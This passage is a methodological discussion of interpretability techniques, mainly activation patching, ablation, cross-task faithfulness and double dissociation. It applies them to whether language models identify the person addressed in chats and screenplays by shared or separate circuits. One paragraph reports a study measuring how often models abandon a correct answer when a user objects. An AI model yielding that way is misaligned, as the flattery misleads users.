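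Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that the failures come from its activations. However, they patched the last token before the answer, starting at about the layer where the answer first becomes readable from the activations. The donor may therefore have supplied a finished answer. In that case, the experiment shows that the formats represent answers compatibly, but not that the model calculates them the same way. Similarly, a patch at "about" in the flat-tyre example could carry the word "his" but no information about who is talking to whom.

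### Controls for a successful transfer

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows that a patch is easy to misread without the right controls. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a head in the first layer seemed to help with adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring its normal activation after an ablation repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats. Copying it from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction raised that log-probability by 1.338 nats, so the patch had moved something general about the prompt rather than the addition operation.

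*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports patches between texts with different emotions, such as rage and grief. The patches succeeded in all 17 pairs, apparently because they conveyed that the text was emotional without specifying the emotion. An activation from a screenplay could likewise convey that one person is replying to another without identifying either.

For a chat in which the user writes "I got a flat tyre", these donors would help to rule out such explanations:

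| Donor | What a similar fall in $D$ would mean |
|---|---|
| The same chat | The patching code is faulty, because this should change nothing |
| A screenplay with "I" | The change of frame caused the fall |
| Prose without dialogue in which the next word is "his" | The patch carries the answer, not information about the addressee |
| A screenplay in which "he" lost his keys | The information about the person does not depend on the flat tyre |
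| Random numbers of the same overall size as the real activation | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect |
| The "He" screenplay, but patching randomly chosen heads | The chosen heads are not special |

A similar fall with the donor about lost keys supports the claim that the head carries information about the person, but a similar fall with the other donors would count against it.

### Why a transfer may fail

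A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the patch may have missed the information. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes patches between sentences with different subjects, such as "linguist" and "actor". Patching worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers. If a chat model moves information from "I" to "about" in layer 10 for chats and in layer 14 for screenplays, a patch at "about" in layer 12 will fail even though the same information arrives later. Researchers should try several layers and positions. They can also patch between a short chat and a long one. If this fails too, the difference between chats and screenplays is probably not the cause.

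The same head can also represent information differently in each format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) examined tasks posed as open-ended questions in English or French and as multiple-choice questions. Patching between formats repeatedly identified some of the same heads as patching within one format, including one in Llama 3.1 70B that was always among the top five. These heads drove the model's answers in every format, although their activations differed between formats. Other heads had similar activations in all formats but did not appear to drive the answers. Comparing a head's activations in chats and screenplays therefore does not establish whether it drives the model's output in both.

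The receiver can also contain information that contradicts the donor. A chat containing "I got a flat tyre" still contains the word "I" after the patch, and other components can read it. Quirke tested this with a vector that represents a task. Adding the vector to prompts that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but adding it never worked when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. Quirke also tested heads in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five kinds of calculation. About 8 of the 15 combinations of model and calculation received the full test, and no head transferred a calculation cleanly in any of them. Quirke does not conclude from this that the heads carry no transferable information, because the method had not been shown to work against explicit instructions in these models.

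A useful check is to patch the donor activation into another text in the same format. If a chat's "He" activation has no effect on another chat, its lack of effect on a screenplay is not evidence of a difference between the two formats.

### Noising and denoising across frames

If the behaviour under study is saying "your" to the user, patching from "He" to "I" is noising, and the reverse is denoising. The formula for $E$ works in both directions, and researchers need both because the model may combine the same components differently in each frame.

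Suppose two heads identify the user in both frames, but either head is enough in chats and both are needed in screenplays. Noising one head would then have an effect only in screenplays, and denoising it would have an effect only in chats. Either test alone would therefore make the head look specific to one frame.

General damage to the model's computation can also produce a large effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that makes a model's predictions more uniform will lower the wrong answer's score and so improve the difference between the scores. In the flat-tyre chat, a patch that made "your" and "his" equally likely would give $D = 0$. The normalised effect would be $3/5 = 0.6$ for noising and $2/5 = 0.4$ for denoising, even though the patch had transferred nothing. The risk is greater when the donor comes from another frame, because later components may never have received such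 an activation in a chat.

A change in the sign of $D$ is more convincing, especially if it happens in both directions. Researchers should also check the probability of each word separately, because a patch that transfers "He" should make "his" more likely, whereas general damage might only make "your" less likely.

### When patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can give different answers about which components matter, even without measurement error. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, demonstrates this with a simplified model in which each component adds its own contribution to a score. Let $a$ be a component's activation and $w$ its influence on the score. The two interventions then change the score by

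$$\text{patching: } w(a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{receiver}}), \qquad \text{ablation: } -w\,a_{\text{receiver}}$$

The effect of patching a component depends on the difference between the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends only on its activation in the receiver, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

In the flat-tyre chat, Khemais's example could involve two heads whose activations add up to $D$. Each head has an activation of 1 after "I" and −0.5 after "He", so $D$ is 2 after "I" and −1 after "He". Copying one head's activation from the "I" prompt into the "He" prompt gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the model switches from "his" to "your". Setting one head to zero in the "He" prompt gives −0.5, and the model still chooses "his". Each head therefore seems able to determine the answer when patched, even though the model seems able to do without either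 one when it is ablated. This can happen without any backup head changing its behaviour.

If a head has the same activation after "I" and "He", patching that activation from one text into the other has no effect, even if ablating the head would change the answer.

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to recall the partner of a symbol. Each prompt had a marker indicating whether it showed the symbol itself or a stand-in for it. In one model, patching the first layer's MLP block between these two formats had a median effect of 1.04 and changed the model's top answer in 85% of cases. But after Khemais removed the corresponding information from the block's weights, the model still answered 57% of prompts in the receiver's format correctly. The ablation reduced accuracy, but much less than the patching result might suggest. Because the models were tiny and the task was artificial,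 the experiment does not show how often patching and ablation disagree like this in chat models.

The theory also predicts which errors an ablation will cause. If an ablation removes the whole difference between two prompts and affects them symmetrically, both end up at the mean of their original scores. In the earlier invented results, $D$ was 3.0 and −2.0 in the chat, so the mean is 0.5. In the quoted exchange it was 1.5 and −3.5, so the mean is −1.0. After the ablation, the model would always choose "your" in the chat and "his" in the quoted exchange. A researcher who tested only the "I" prompts would find no errors in the chat and only errors in the quoted exchange, although the ablation had removed the same distinction from both.

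Real ablations rarely meet these conditions exactly. In Khemais's main experiment, both prompts ended up on the side of zero predicted by their mean in 44.5% of cases. Testing "I" and "He" in every frame makes the prediction unnecessary.

### Cross-task faithfulness

Exchanging activations tests whether components carry compatible information. Researchers can also test whether one task's circuit can perform another task, which Hanna and colleagues call cross-task faithfulness. They run the model on a clean prompt, but every connection outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

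$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here $m$ is the intact model's performance, $m_C$ is its performance with only the circuit's connections intact, and $m_\emptyset$ is its performance on the corrupted prompt. For example, $D$ is 2.5 after "I" in the screenplay and −2.0 after "He". If the model scores 1.6 using only the chat circuit, the circuit's faithfulness on screenplays is $3.6/4.5 = 0.8$.

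Some neuroscientists argue that one brain network handles language itself, while reasoning and knowledge of the world rely on other regions. This claim led Hanna and colleagues to ask whether language models have a similar division between formal tasks, which require correct grammar and vocabulary, and functional tasks, which require using language to reason or recall facts.

| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
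|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject ("The keys on the cabinet *are*") | Choosing the recipient in the John and Mary task |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | Tracking which object is in which box |
| Choosing "never" or "ever" | Recalling the colour of an object |
| Naming a category ("Roses are a type of *flower*") | Completing a war's end date with a later year |
| Forming the plural of an invented word | Naming a country's capital |

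They also included the reverse of the last task, naming the country from its capital. The five base models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The researchers used 500 examples to find the circuit for each task, with the 85% threshold mentioned earlier.

| Median across pairs of tasks | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
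|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (Jaccard index) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cross-task faithfulness | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlap scores showed little sign of a division. The two tasks about capitals had an overlap of 0.43, and the tasks about names, boxes and colours averaged 0.27, but the formal tasks as a whole did not form a group. Removing the connections common to every circuit, most of which linked MLP blocks, reduced the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

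The researchers also checked whether functional circuits overlapped with formal ones only because the functional tasks used language. They added arithmetic and repeating a random token, two tasks that don't use ordinary language. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits. The functional circuits did not generally contain the formal ones either.

Cross-task faithfulness separated the tasks more clearly. The formal tasks formed one group, most functional tasks formed a second, and the two tasks about capitals formed a third. The separation was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons.

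The measures give different results because overlap weights every connection equally, while faithfulness depends on how much each connection contributes. Suppose a chat circuit and a screenplay circuit each have 200 connections. If they share only 20, their Jaccard index is 0.05, but those 20 might account for most of each circuit's effect on the model's output. If they share 180, the index is 0.82, but the screenplay circuit could still fail on chats because it lacks one essential connection.

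Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of similarity, but a circuit can score well because it happens to leave out components that work against the right answer, and a threshold other than 0.85 could change the results. The scores were also low, with a typical formal circuit recovering only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. The results therefore support some similarity between these circuits rather than a single circuit for grammar.

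### Applying both tests to chats and screenplays

When researchers run the chat and screenplay circuits on each other's texts, they should take the corrupted values from the "He" version in the same frame. A circuit that reaches 0.85 on its own frame and 0.80 on the other works almost equally well on both. Circuits of the same size for unrelated tasks provide a baseline.

Suppose the chat circuit scores 0.80 on screenplays, but the screenplay circuit scores only 0.30 on chats. The chat circuit would then contain nearly everything the model needs for screenplays, plus something only chats require. We would expect this if a chat-only component turns on components that chats and screenplays share. But a larger circuit can also score higher simply because it includes more of the model, so the researcher should repeat the test with circuits of equal size.

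Cross-task faithfulness and activation patching can also disagree:

| | Activations transfer between frames | Activations do not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **Each circuit works on the other frame** | The frames probably share both the components and the form of the information | The same components may represent the information differently in each frame |
| **Each circuit fails on the other frame** | The frames share information, but each needs some connections that the other circuit lacks | The mechanisms may be separate, if the controls rule out differences in position and format |

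If the circuit found in chats also works on screenplays, and the one found in screenplays works on chats, but activations do not transfer between them, it would be hard to defend the claim that the circuit is specific to dialogue with the user. The model would still be using the same components to identify the addressee in both kinds of text.

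## Double dissociation as a test of separate mechanisms

Neuropsychologists study how the mind is organised by comparing what patients can and cannot do after brain damage. In a dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. A double dissociation adds a second case, in which damage somewhere else has the opposite effect. A researcher who ablates parts of a language model can look for the same pattern, with one set of components that the model needs for chats but not for screenplays, and another set for which the reverse is true.

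### From brain damage to separate abilities

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Monkeys with temporal lobe damage had become worse at telling objects apart by sight but not by touch. Teuber pointed out that this might only mean the visual task was easier to disrupt. To show that the damage was specific to vision, researchers also had to find damage that impaired touch about as badly and left vision intact.

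Around 1970, Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, K.F., who could repeat only one or two digits straight after hearing them but had normal long-term memory. Patients with amnesia often have the reverse problem. Many psychologists took the two conditions together as evidence that short-term and long-term memory are separate systems.

In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Shallice warned against assuming that every double dissociation reveals separate modules. If the mind has separate modules, we should expect double dissociations, but other kinds of system might produce them too.

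### Two tasks on one difficulty curve

Teuber's worry about single dissociations applies directly to language models. Suppose a model uses the same signal to identify the addressee in chats and in screenplays, but chats need more of it. Let accuracy on both follow one curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - d)}}$$

Here $s$ is the signal strength and $d$ is the task difficulty. In this invented example, $d$ is 5 for chats and 2 for screenplays.

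| Signal strength | Accuracy on chats | Accuracy on screenplays |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (intact model) | 95% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

An ablation that weakens the signal from 8 to 5 lowers performance by 45 points on chats and by fewer than 5 on screenplays. The ablated components look specific to chats, but the model uses them in exactly the same way for both. Performance drops less on screenplays only because their signal exceeds what is needed by a wider margin.

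This model cannot produce the other half of a double dissociation. Weakening the signal enough to halve the accuracy on screenplays leaves almost no accuracy on chats. More generally, no pair of tasks can show a double dissociation if both improve as one quantity increases, whatever the shape of their curves. If the language model is worse at chats after ablation 1 than after ablation 2, ablation 1 must have left less of the quantity, so the language model must be at least as bad at screenplays after ablation 1. A result in which ablation 1 is worse for chats and ablation 2 is worse for screenplays therefore rules out a single quantity as the explanation.

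Shallice stressed that the comparison has to be between patients on the same task. Suppose a model scores 40% on chats and 60% on screenplays after one ablation, and 85% on chats and 70% on screenplays after another. It scores higher on both after the second ablation, which may have removed less of the same signal. The scores therefore don't establish a double dissociation, even though the model does better on screenplays than on chats after the first ablation and the reverse after the second.

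### Calculating the interaction

Suppose an intact model scores 90% on both kinds of text. The researcher ablates two sets of components, one found in chats and one found in screenplays, and measures the loss in percentage points:

| Ablated set | Loss on chats | Loss on screenplays |
|---|---|---|
| Chat set | 50 | 5 |
| Screenplay set | 4 | 45 |

The interaction measures how much the difference between the two losses depends on which set is missing. Writing $L_{A,B}$ for the loss on text $A$ after ablating the set for text $B$, with $c$ for chats and $s$ for screenplays, it is

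$$I = (L_{c,c} - L_{s,c}) - (L_{c,s} - L_{s,s}) = (50 - 5) - (4 - 45) = 86$$

Rearranging the terms gives $(50 - 4) + (45 - 5)$, the sum of the specificity gaps for chats and screenplays. An interaction of zero would mean that one set does the same extra damage on both kinds of text.

Besides finding a large interaction, the researcher has to check that each set does more damage than the other on its own text. If ablating the chat set lowered accuracy on chats by 86 points and no ablation did any other damage, the interaction would also be 86, but this would be a single dissociation. Here the chat set does more damage to chats (50 points against 4) and the screenplay set does more to screenplays (45 against 5). Measuring log-probability instead of accuracy could change the size of the interaction, but it would not reverse either comparison as long as the damaged models rank in the same order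 on both measures.

### Double dissociations without modules

Several psychologists have built or described systems that produce double dissociations without a separate module for each task. David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) examined a neural network that read words aloud by way of their meaning. No part of it was reserved for concrete words such as "desk" or abstract words such as "truth". Damage to the connections leading from spelling towards meaning mainly impaired abstract words, while severe damage to the connections that corrected an approximate meaning mainly impaired concrete ones. Concrete words depended more on this correction because the network represented them with more features of meaning.

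One reply is that the double dissociation correctly revealed a difference in function between the two groups of connections, and that the mistake would be to call the groups a concrete-word module and an abstract-word module. A researcher could make the same mistake with chats and screenplays. If the chats are short and the screenplays are long, ablating heads that carry information over long distances might harm only the screenplays, and ablating heads that read turn markers might harm only the chats. Neither set of heads would have anything to do with dialogue as such. Matched texts and minimal pairs make this mistake less likely.

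Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett raised a statistical objection in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (1998). They trained a single network to inflect nouns and verbs, then randomly damaged many copies of it. Most damaged copies had similar problems with both tasks, but by chance a few did much worse on nouns and a few did much worse on verbs. Anyone who saw only these extreme cases would have concluded that the network had separate modules. Neuropsychologists often publish studies of single patients because the patients are unusual, so the same selection could affect their evidence.

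This objection may matter less for large networks. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that double dissociations in networks without modules tend to be an artefact of small size, because removing a few units from a small network can have large and uneven effects. Unlike neuropsychologists, researchers who study language models can also choose the two sets on one group of prompts, test them on another, and compare the results with those from hundreds of random sets of the same size. If removing any of the random sets lowers performance on chats by at most 10 points more than on screenplays, chance is a poor explanation for a difference of 45 points.

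John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (1988) that the argument against a single quantity assumes both tasks improve as that quantity increases. A single quantity could still produce a double dissociation if increasing it improved performance on chats and worsened it on screenplays. For example, a model might have a general tendency to write "your". If the prompts call for "your" in chats and "his" in screenplays, an ablation that lowers this tendency could hurt performance only on chats, and one that raises it could hurt performance only on screenplays. Testing the "I" and "He" versions in both frames guards against this particular case.

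Dunn and Kirsner recommended looking for what they called a reversed association, in which scores on two tasks move together in some comparisons and in opposite directions in others. The invented results above contain one if we include the intact model:

| Model | Accuracy on chats | Accuracy on screenplays |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% |
| Without the chat set | 40% | 85% |
| Without the screenplay set | 86% | 45% |

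The intact model scores higher on both tasks than the model without the chat set. The model without the screenplay set scores higher than the model without the chat set on one task and lower on the other. If each task's score either always rises or always falls as a quantity increases, no single quantity can produce all three rows, so at least two must be involved. These could be properties of one interconnected network, so the result doesn't establish that the model has two modules.

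### The same pattern with patching

With activation patching, the researcher can ask whether each set also carries the information about who got the flat tyre. The researcher patches a set from a "He" prompt into an "I" prompt in the same frame and calculates the normalised effect. In an ideal result, each set would transfer this information only in its own frame:

| Patched set | "He" chat into "I" chat | "He" screenplay into "I" screenplay |
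|---|---|---|
| Chat set | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Screenplay set | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The interaction of these invented effects is $(0.80 - 0.05) - (0.05 - 0.75) = 1.45$. Together with the ablation results, this would be strong evidence that the model stores the person in different components for the two kinds of text. If so, copying the chat set's activations from a screenplay into a chat should have little effect, because in the screenplay those activations contain no information about the person.

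Ablation may show a double dissociation when patching does not. If patching neither set has an effect, even in its own frame, the sets are probably necessary for some other reason, such as recognising the format. If patching one set works in both frames, that set carries information for both chats and screenplays, and the claim of separate mechanisms becomes hard to defend.

### Copying and memory in small transformers

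The clearest example in a transformer comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who trained a model to have two mechanisms. They had found that circuits for rare and common words were interchangeable, and they needed to know whether their circuit comparisons would detect a real difference. They created a task in which a cue token at the start of the prompt determines the rule. The prompt then lists six different tokens and repeats one of them. Under one cue, the model has to give the token that followed the repeated one in the list. Under the other, it has to ignore the list and give the repeated token's partner from a fixed table memorised in training.

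They trained ten transformers, each with four layers and four heads per layer, that differed only in their random seeds. Seven learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. In these seven, they ablated all the attention heads in the last three layers, and separately all the MLP blocks in those layers, by replacing activations with their means. Under criteria they had set beforehand, one ablation had to lower accuracy on one rule by at least 50 percentage points and leave accuracy on the other rule within 10 points of normal, and the other ablation had to do the reverse.

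Six of the seven models passed. In one of them, the losses were:

| Ablated group | Loss on copying | Loss on memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 100 | 0 |
| MLP blocks | 1 | 80 |

The interaction is $(100 - 0) - (1 - 80) = 179$ points, out of a possible 200. The seventh model failed because it also used attention for the memorised answers. So two models can learn the same rules from the same kind of training but differ in whether they use separate mechanisms.

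The researchers then searched for circuits in the six models that had passed. The Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits from repeated searches on the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Connections found only for one rule did not help with the other. Their transfer efficiency was about −6%, compared with 81–97% for connections found only in one band of rare or common words. Circuits for separate mechanisms can therefore look very different from the interchangeable circuits found for word frequency.

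The example is an easy case. Only attention can move a token from the list to the end of the prompt, so the copying rule almost certainly needs it, and an MLP block is a natural place for a memorised table. The ablated groups were also very large, covering every head or every MLP block in three of the four layers. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that success here doesn't show their method would detect two competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model. If a model uses separate mechanisms for chats and screenplays, each would probably need both attention and MLP blocks, and a researcher would have to find much smaller sets of components to ablate.

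### A report task and its control

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) provides a more natural test by comparing two questions about the same text. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B a table of four languages and a three-sentence passage. The report task asked what language the passage was in, and the control task asked whether it contained a question mark. Both prompts ended in "Answer:". Mazaheri ablated parts of layer 39 at the last twelve tokens, using 50 passages per task. The intact model was 98% accurate on the report task and 92% on the control.

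| Ablated part of layer 39 | Replacement | Loss on report task | Loss on control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Mean | 60 | −8 (a gain) |
| MLP block | Mean | 0 | 2 |
| Residual stream | Zero | 44 | 50 |
| MLP block | Zero | 0 | 22 |

Neither mean ablation nor zero ablation produces a double dissociation on its own. With mean ablation, removing the residual stream harms only the report task, but removing the MLP block lowers performance on the control task by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. With zero ablation, removing the MLP block harms only the control task, but removing the residual stream harms both tasks. Comparing the top and bottom rows appears to show a double dissociation, with an interaction of $(60 + 8) - (0 - 22) = 90$, because the two rows use different kinds of ablation.

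The interaction with mean ablation alone is still $(60 + 8) - (0 - 2) = 70$, even though the result is a single dissociation. The individual losses are therefore more informative than the interaction. With zero ablation, the interaction is only 16. Mazaheri doesn't claim a double dissociation and uses the bottom row only to show that accuracy on the control task could fall.

The control task's gain under mean ablation also needs an explanation. Mazaheri took a separate mean for each task, excluding the passage being tested. If most of the passages had no question mark, the mean would favour "No", and the model could score well without using any information from the tested passage. A control with four equally common answers would avoid this. The residual stream combines the output of all earlier layers, so the result shows where the model keeps information about the language but not which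 components put it there.

In one patching experiment, Mazaheri copied activations from a prompt about a passage in another language and measured how strongly that language became readable from the model's later activations. Patching the residual stream, the attention output and a single head in layer 39 all raised this by almost the same amount, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Patching the residual stream made the model choose the answer predicted from the other passage in 29 of 80 cases, compared with 1 for the attention output and none for the head. Researchers who use patching to test for a double dissociation should therefore measure whether a patch changes "your" to "his" in the model's output, and not only whether they can read "he" from the activations.

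The choice of donors also affects which components appear significant. In a second task, tracking objects as they changed places, Mazaheri paired the prompts with four different sets of donors. Of 42 components, between 15 and 23 had a significant effect with each set, but only 14 had one with all four. Ten of the twelve unstable components that Mazaheri describes were single heads with small effects. With only one set of donors, a head could easily seem to carry information in chats but not in screenplays.

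### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind, with 46 tasks and six instruction-tuned models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks: 8 tested grammar and vocabulary, 20 formal reasoning such as arithmetic and computer code, 9 physical reasoning, and 9 social reasoning. Each task consisted of minimal pairs, such as "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition", followed by a question about how Ali feels.

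For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of neurons. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. The researchers then replaced the activations of each task's neurons with their values from the other prompt in the pair and tested the model on all the other tasks.

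| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The pattern also held in the other direction, since performance on each domain's tasks fell more when that domain's neurons were removed than when another domain's were. Together, the two results show a double dissociation between domains on average. Removing language neurons caused grammatical errors but mostly left the reasoning intact, while removing neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, because removing its neurons had a fairly small effect.

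Replacing neurons with their values from the other prompt could exaggerate the separation, because it has no effect on neurons that have the same value in both prompts. However, Han and colleagues found similar results with zero and mean ablation. They also tested whether shared vocabulary could explain the groups, since social tasks mention feelings and physical tasks mention materials. GPT-2 can represent such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other, which suggests that vocabulary alone does not explain the groups. Further checks that controlled for similarity in meaning supported this conclusion.

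The results fit the finding that circuits of neurons are far more specific than circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks. A search for a double dissociation between chats and screenplays should probably include neurons or features as well as heads.

They don't make such a double dissociation likely, though. Choosing "your" for the right person is closer to the language tasks than to physics, and the task is the same in chats and screenplays. Removing the neurons for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by about 20%, so tasks this similar tend to share neurons. For a double dissociation, the model would have to process chats and screenplays more differently than it processes, for example, two kinds of grammatical agreement.

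### Entangled language disorders

Human language disorders provide a classic contrast of this kind. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to produce both patterns in 11 language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

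The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia, and on garbled model output so that it would not mistake garbled text for aphasia. They asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. For each model and prompt, they ablated attention heads one after another until the classifier gave the target type, Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, a probability above 0.5. They started with the heads whose ablation made the answer most like the target type. They then restored every head they could while keeping the probability above 0.5. This produced Broca-like speech in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and prompt, and Wernicke-like speech in 17.

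The sets of heads found for the two disorders overlapped too much to show a double dissociation. Across the 13 pairs that the researchers could compare, the Broca and Wernicke sets for the same model and prompt shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set, three times the overlap expected by chance. When ablating a single head made an answer more Broca-like, the answer usually became more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

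The disorders also almost disappeared on new prompts. The ablated models still produced damaged language, but only 1 of 184 answers had the intended type of aphasia. We would expect this from Juola and Plunkett's objection. Each search tried many sets of heads and kept one that pushed a single answer across a threshold, so the chosen set may have produced the disorder in that answer by chance. If the researchers had reported only the original prompts, the two disorders would have looked much more distinct than they were.

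Steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations instead of removing heads, worked better. For each disorder, the direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on patients' transcripts and on those of healthy speakers. Across seven models, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 answers from the same models with ablated heads. Human experts found the intended type more often than the classifier did, but many of the steered answers were garbled.

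The Broca and Wernicke directions were nearly parallel, with median cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.90. After the researchers removed the direction common to all types of aphasia, the remainders pointed away from each other, with cosines of −0.65 to −0.41. Adding only the Wernicke remainder made the classifier label the answer as Wernicke's aphasia for every model and prompt. The models represented the two disorders mostly in the same way, with a small difference that determined the type. The same could be true of chats and screenplays, and ablating whole heads would be a poor way to find out.

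### A switch that only chats need

Part of a model can be specific to chats even when researchers find no double dissociation. Suppose a chat-only switch turns on machinery that the model also uses to identify the addressee in screenplays. Ablating the switch would harm performance only on chats, while ablating the machinery would harm it on both. There might be no set of components whose ablation harms performance only on screenplays, so a researcher who insisted on a double dissociation would reject the switch even though it is specific to chats.

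The invented results below show what to expect instead, as long as the ablation doesn't set the switch to its mean value over chats, which would leave it on.

| Ablated set | Loss on chats | Loss on screenplays |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 50 | 3 |
| Shared machinery | 55 | 50 |
| Random components | 2 | 2 |

The interaction between the switch and the shared machinery is $(50 - 3) - (55 - 50) = 42$. But removing the shared machinery impairs performance on both kinds of text more than removing the switch, so the result is only a single dissociation. The difficulty curve could explain it if the supposed switch is just a small part of the machinery and removing it affects chats more because they are harder.

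To exclude this, the researcher can make the screenplays harder, for example by adding lines from other characters between Ben's remark and Ana's reply. The next step is to weaken the shared machinery only partly and compare the result with removing the switch:

| Intervention | Loss on chats | Loss on difficult screenplays |
|---|---|---|
| Switch removed | 50 | 4 |
| Shared machinery weakened | 10 | 40 |

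Removing the switch hurts performance more on chats than on the difficult screenplays, and weakening the machinery does the reverse. A single quantity that helps both tasks cannot produce this pattern, for the same reason that it cannot produce a double dissociation. The researcher can therefore guard against the difficulty explanation just as well without finding components that only screenplays need.

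Patching can then test whether the switch works as the hypothesis claims:

- In a chat without the switch, restoring the shared machinery's normal activations should bring back "your".
- Copying the switch's activations from a "He" chat into an "I" chat should change nothing, because the switch is on in both.
- Copying the shared machinery's activations from "He" to "I" should make "his" more likely in both chats and screenplays.

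If all three predictions hold, the model has a chat-specific part, but it only detects that a reply to the user is due. The components that determine who "you" refers to are not specific to chats.

The opposite error is also possible, because the model might have a separate switch for screenplays that responds to character names in capital letters. Removing either the chat switch or the screenplay switch would then harm only that kind of text, producing a perfect double dissociation even if both switches turned on the same machinery. Before concluding that the mechanisms are entirely separate, researchers therefore have to look for a third set of components whose removal harms both chats and screenplays but not ordinary prose.

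## Statistical requirements for a specificity claim

An ablation may damage chats more than screenplays only because of the particular prompts in the experiment. Researchers use statistical tests to estimate how large such chance differences can be, but many test the wrong quantity.

### Testing the difference itself

Suppose ablating a head lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points on chats and by 6 on screenplays, each with a standard error of 4 points. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from sample to sample. A loss is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than about twice its standard error, so only the loss on chats is significant. A researcher might conclude that the model needs the head for chats but not for screenplays.

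This conclusion is about the difference between the two losses, which the researcher has not tested. The direct test divides the difference by its own standard error:

$$z = \frac{12 - 6}{\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2}} = 1.06$$

If the head were equally important for both kinds of text, a difference at least this large would occur about 29% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to 17 points, so the data are consistent with anything from slightly more damage on screenplays to much more damage on chats.

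The calculation assumes that the chats and screenplays contain unrelated scenarios. If every scenario appears as both a chat and a screenplay, the researcher can calculate the difference for each scenario and average the results, which cancels out much of the variation between scenarios. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two losses, the standard error of the difference falls from 5.7 to 2.5 points, and the same 6-point difference becomes significant.

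Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 neuroscience articles from five leading journals. In 157 articles, the researchers had reason to compare two effects. They tested the difference in 78 of these, and in the other 79 they reported only that one effect was significant and the other was not. In about a third of the 79, the missing test would clearly have been significant, so the conclusions were not always wrong. In a well-known example of the mistake, the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect on a game involving trust but not on a game involving only risk. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* criticises the original researchers for concluding that oxytocin "specifically affects trust" without comparing the two effects.

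The direct test can also reveal a difference that separate tests miss. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured how often models give up a correct answer when a user objects. On the same 36 questions, moving an instruction about the answer's format from the objection to the original question raised this rate by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B. The decrease was not significant on its own, but the difference between the models was (p = 0.0059).

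### Supporting a claim of no effect

A non-significant loss on screenplays may mean that the head doesn't matter there, or that the researcher tested too few screenplays to find out. In these invented results, the loss is exactly the same in both frames:

| Frame | Prompts | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Loss (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
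| Chat | 1,000 | 125 | 25 | 10 | 7.7 to 12.3 |
| Screenplay | 40 | 5 | 1 | 10 | −1.6 to 21.6 |

The head may matter as much for screenplays as for chats, even though only the loss on chats is significant. The screenplay sample is so small that its interval includes losses twice as large as the one on chats, so these results don't show that the head is specific to chats.

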